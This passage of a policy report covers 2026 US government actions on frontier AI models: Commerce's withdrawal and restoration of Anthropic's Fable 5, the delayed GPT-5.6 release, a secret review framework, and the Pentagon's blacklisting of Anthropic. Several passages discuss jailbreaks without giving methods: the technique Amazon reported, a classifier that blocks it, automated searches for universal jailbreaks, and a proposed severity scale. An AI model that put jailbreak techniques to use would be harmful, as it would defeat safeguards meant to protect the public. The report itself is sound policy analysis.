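On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reported that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before the version built for the public because officials were choosing the users as well as judging the safeguards.

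Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. An additional classifier now blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so fixing what the company considered a minor fault caused legitimate users lasting inconvenience.

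DW, the German broadcaster, described a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick attributed the decision to promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

1. It will give government testers earlier and wider access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
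2. It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
3. It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
4. It will work with officials and competitors on a shared voluntary standard for testing and security.

Much of this continued existing work, since Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so early access alone would not have prevented the dispute. The two sides lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

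Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A developer that helps write the scale will prefer one that makes its own faults look small, but even an imperfect scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic specific criteria to argue about.

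Anthropic has not published what the 19 days cost it. It had told the public that the government was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it was preparing to sell shares at the time. Bove pointed out that the risk of another shutdown could discourage investors, which gave the company a strong reason to accept whatever terms would end the dispute.

### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

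OpenAI announced its three GPT-5.6 models on the day Lutnick sent his second letter. Sol was the most capable, and Terra and Luna were cheaper. Sam Altman said publicly that, because of a government request, OpenAI was offering a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on".

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* summarised a report that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had raised the concerns behind the request. The administration would approve customers case by case, using criteria that were not known outside the government. OpenAI described the process more mildly to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), who reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company submitted names and the government gave feedback, but under both accounts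 a customer needed the government's clearance.

Sol was fit for release under OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. It therefore fell short of the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The preview restricted Terra too, although OpenAI considered Terra roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

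*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that the White House had cleared the models after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI planned to launch them the next day, so the request delayed general availability by 13 days. Fable 5 was also off the market for the first five of those days, which limited how much business OpenAI could lose to its closest competitor.

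### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's position. That description was formally accurate. No order to OpenAI has become public, and there is no public evidence that any official threatened the company with one. The two White House offices that raised concerns do not issue export licences.

OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Anthropic then received a directive that left it no choice. Both of its models were still under export controls when OpenAI got its own request, so OpenAI's managers would have thought of export law even if nobody mentioned it.

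OpenAI's explanation supports this reading. The company accepted the preview because it believed this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That makes sense only if refusing might have delayed the full launch longer. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

In the same announcement, OpenAI linked the phased release to its own uncertainty about Sol's abilities. Some of this caution may well have been sincere, since outside experts kept testing the safeguards during the preview. But Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch, so it is hard to treat caution as the main cause. The entry for legal duty should be "threatened" because the request changed the launch, and the recent use of export controls made the request very hard to refuse.

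### The framework that nobody outside can read

The 60-day period in Trump's order ended on 1 August. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. The officials exempted open-weight models for the time being but were considering whether to include them.

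The exemption excludes irreversible releases from early review, even though review would matter most for them. It also reflects the limits of a voluntary system. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Chinese developers have no reason to submit their models to American intelligence officials. If only American developers of open models had to wait, users could download a Chinese model in the meantime.

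The White House said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant writing in Tech Policy Press, noted that the agencies do not have to disclose how they assess models either. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, but in November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any.

The framework is therefore complete, but the public does not know which models have gone through it, what level of hacking ability makes a model subject to it, or whether it has changed any launch. This makes later release decisions harder to interpret. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it credited its own researchers. Officials may also have had the model by then and asked for changes, but outsiders cannot find out.

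The government can reasonably keep the tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But it could publish the steps of the review, the time limits and the ways to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the June directive was a reprisal, because Anthropic had been fighting another part of the government, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), since February. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

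Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). It did not agree. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) adds that he gave the Pentagon six months to switch suppliers.

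In most cases where a government intervened, it wanted the developer to be more careful, but here officials punished Anthropic for refusing to remove limits it had set itself. No known law obliged the company to sell the Pentagon a model without those limits, so they were an internal norm. Anthropic lost its defence work because it kept them.

The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under different statutes, and the company has had to challenge them in different courts, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation issued under a military procurement law in March and struck it down on 27 August. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had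 kept trying to work with Anthropic, which it would have been unlikely to do if it feared sabotage. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising them.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces its own limits on a product is not a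 supply-chain risk under the statute, so the Pentagon could not blacklist it on that ground.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the best argument for the Pentagon. The institute, a think tank close to Trump, says that a supplier who can withhold or restrict a critical technology may endanger an operation even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Commanders need to know that a tool will work, and that is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. It is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's first announcement did.

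Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

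Both rulings stand for now. Early decisions in the two courts split the same way in April. MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, reported then that Anthropic could not hold Pentagon contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but contractors could use it elsewhere and other agencies could remain customers. The September ruling appears to have left that division in place.

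### Security, retaliation and the missing statute

In June, no American statute clearly authorized officials to stop a dangerous release, so the Commerce Department used the powers it had. State laws on frontier models still allow only civil penalties. Mayer Brown doubted the legal theory but found a factual basis in the public record for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have done something similar, though it strongly opposes the resulting system.

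Its main objection is that the president now decides, in secret, who may release a model and who may use it first. Nothing prevents him from approving one company's product and blocking its competitor's, or from giving his own party early access before an election. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government had created "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, criticised the lack of consistent rules, and Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the interventions a "shadow AI policy". By comparison, China's approval process enforces censorship but has a published pass mark.

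The evidence that Commerce meant to punish Anthropic in June is weak. Another company's report prompted the directive, officials lifted it in under three weeks, and they soon asked OpenAI to restrict a model too. Anthropic had also worked closely with several agencies on the approach behind the executive order. But Lin found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic four months earlier, and Anthropic received a binding directive while OpenAI received a request. Amodei's resistance, as reported by Politico, could explain that difference without a motive to punish. Genuine alarm and the lack of a normal procedure seem the more likely cause. Commerce could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

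On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The position has some credibility because Anthropic stated it while a government order was costing it money. It also suits a large developer, which can afford lawyers and staff to deal with regulators. According to the Just Security essay on the executive order, leading companies may gain from writing the rules together with officials, while smaller ones struggle to become trusted partners.

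The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Commerce could have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would then have had to explain what the jailbreak made possible, and Anthropic could have shown a judge that Claude Haiku 4.5 could do the same things.
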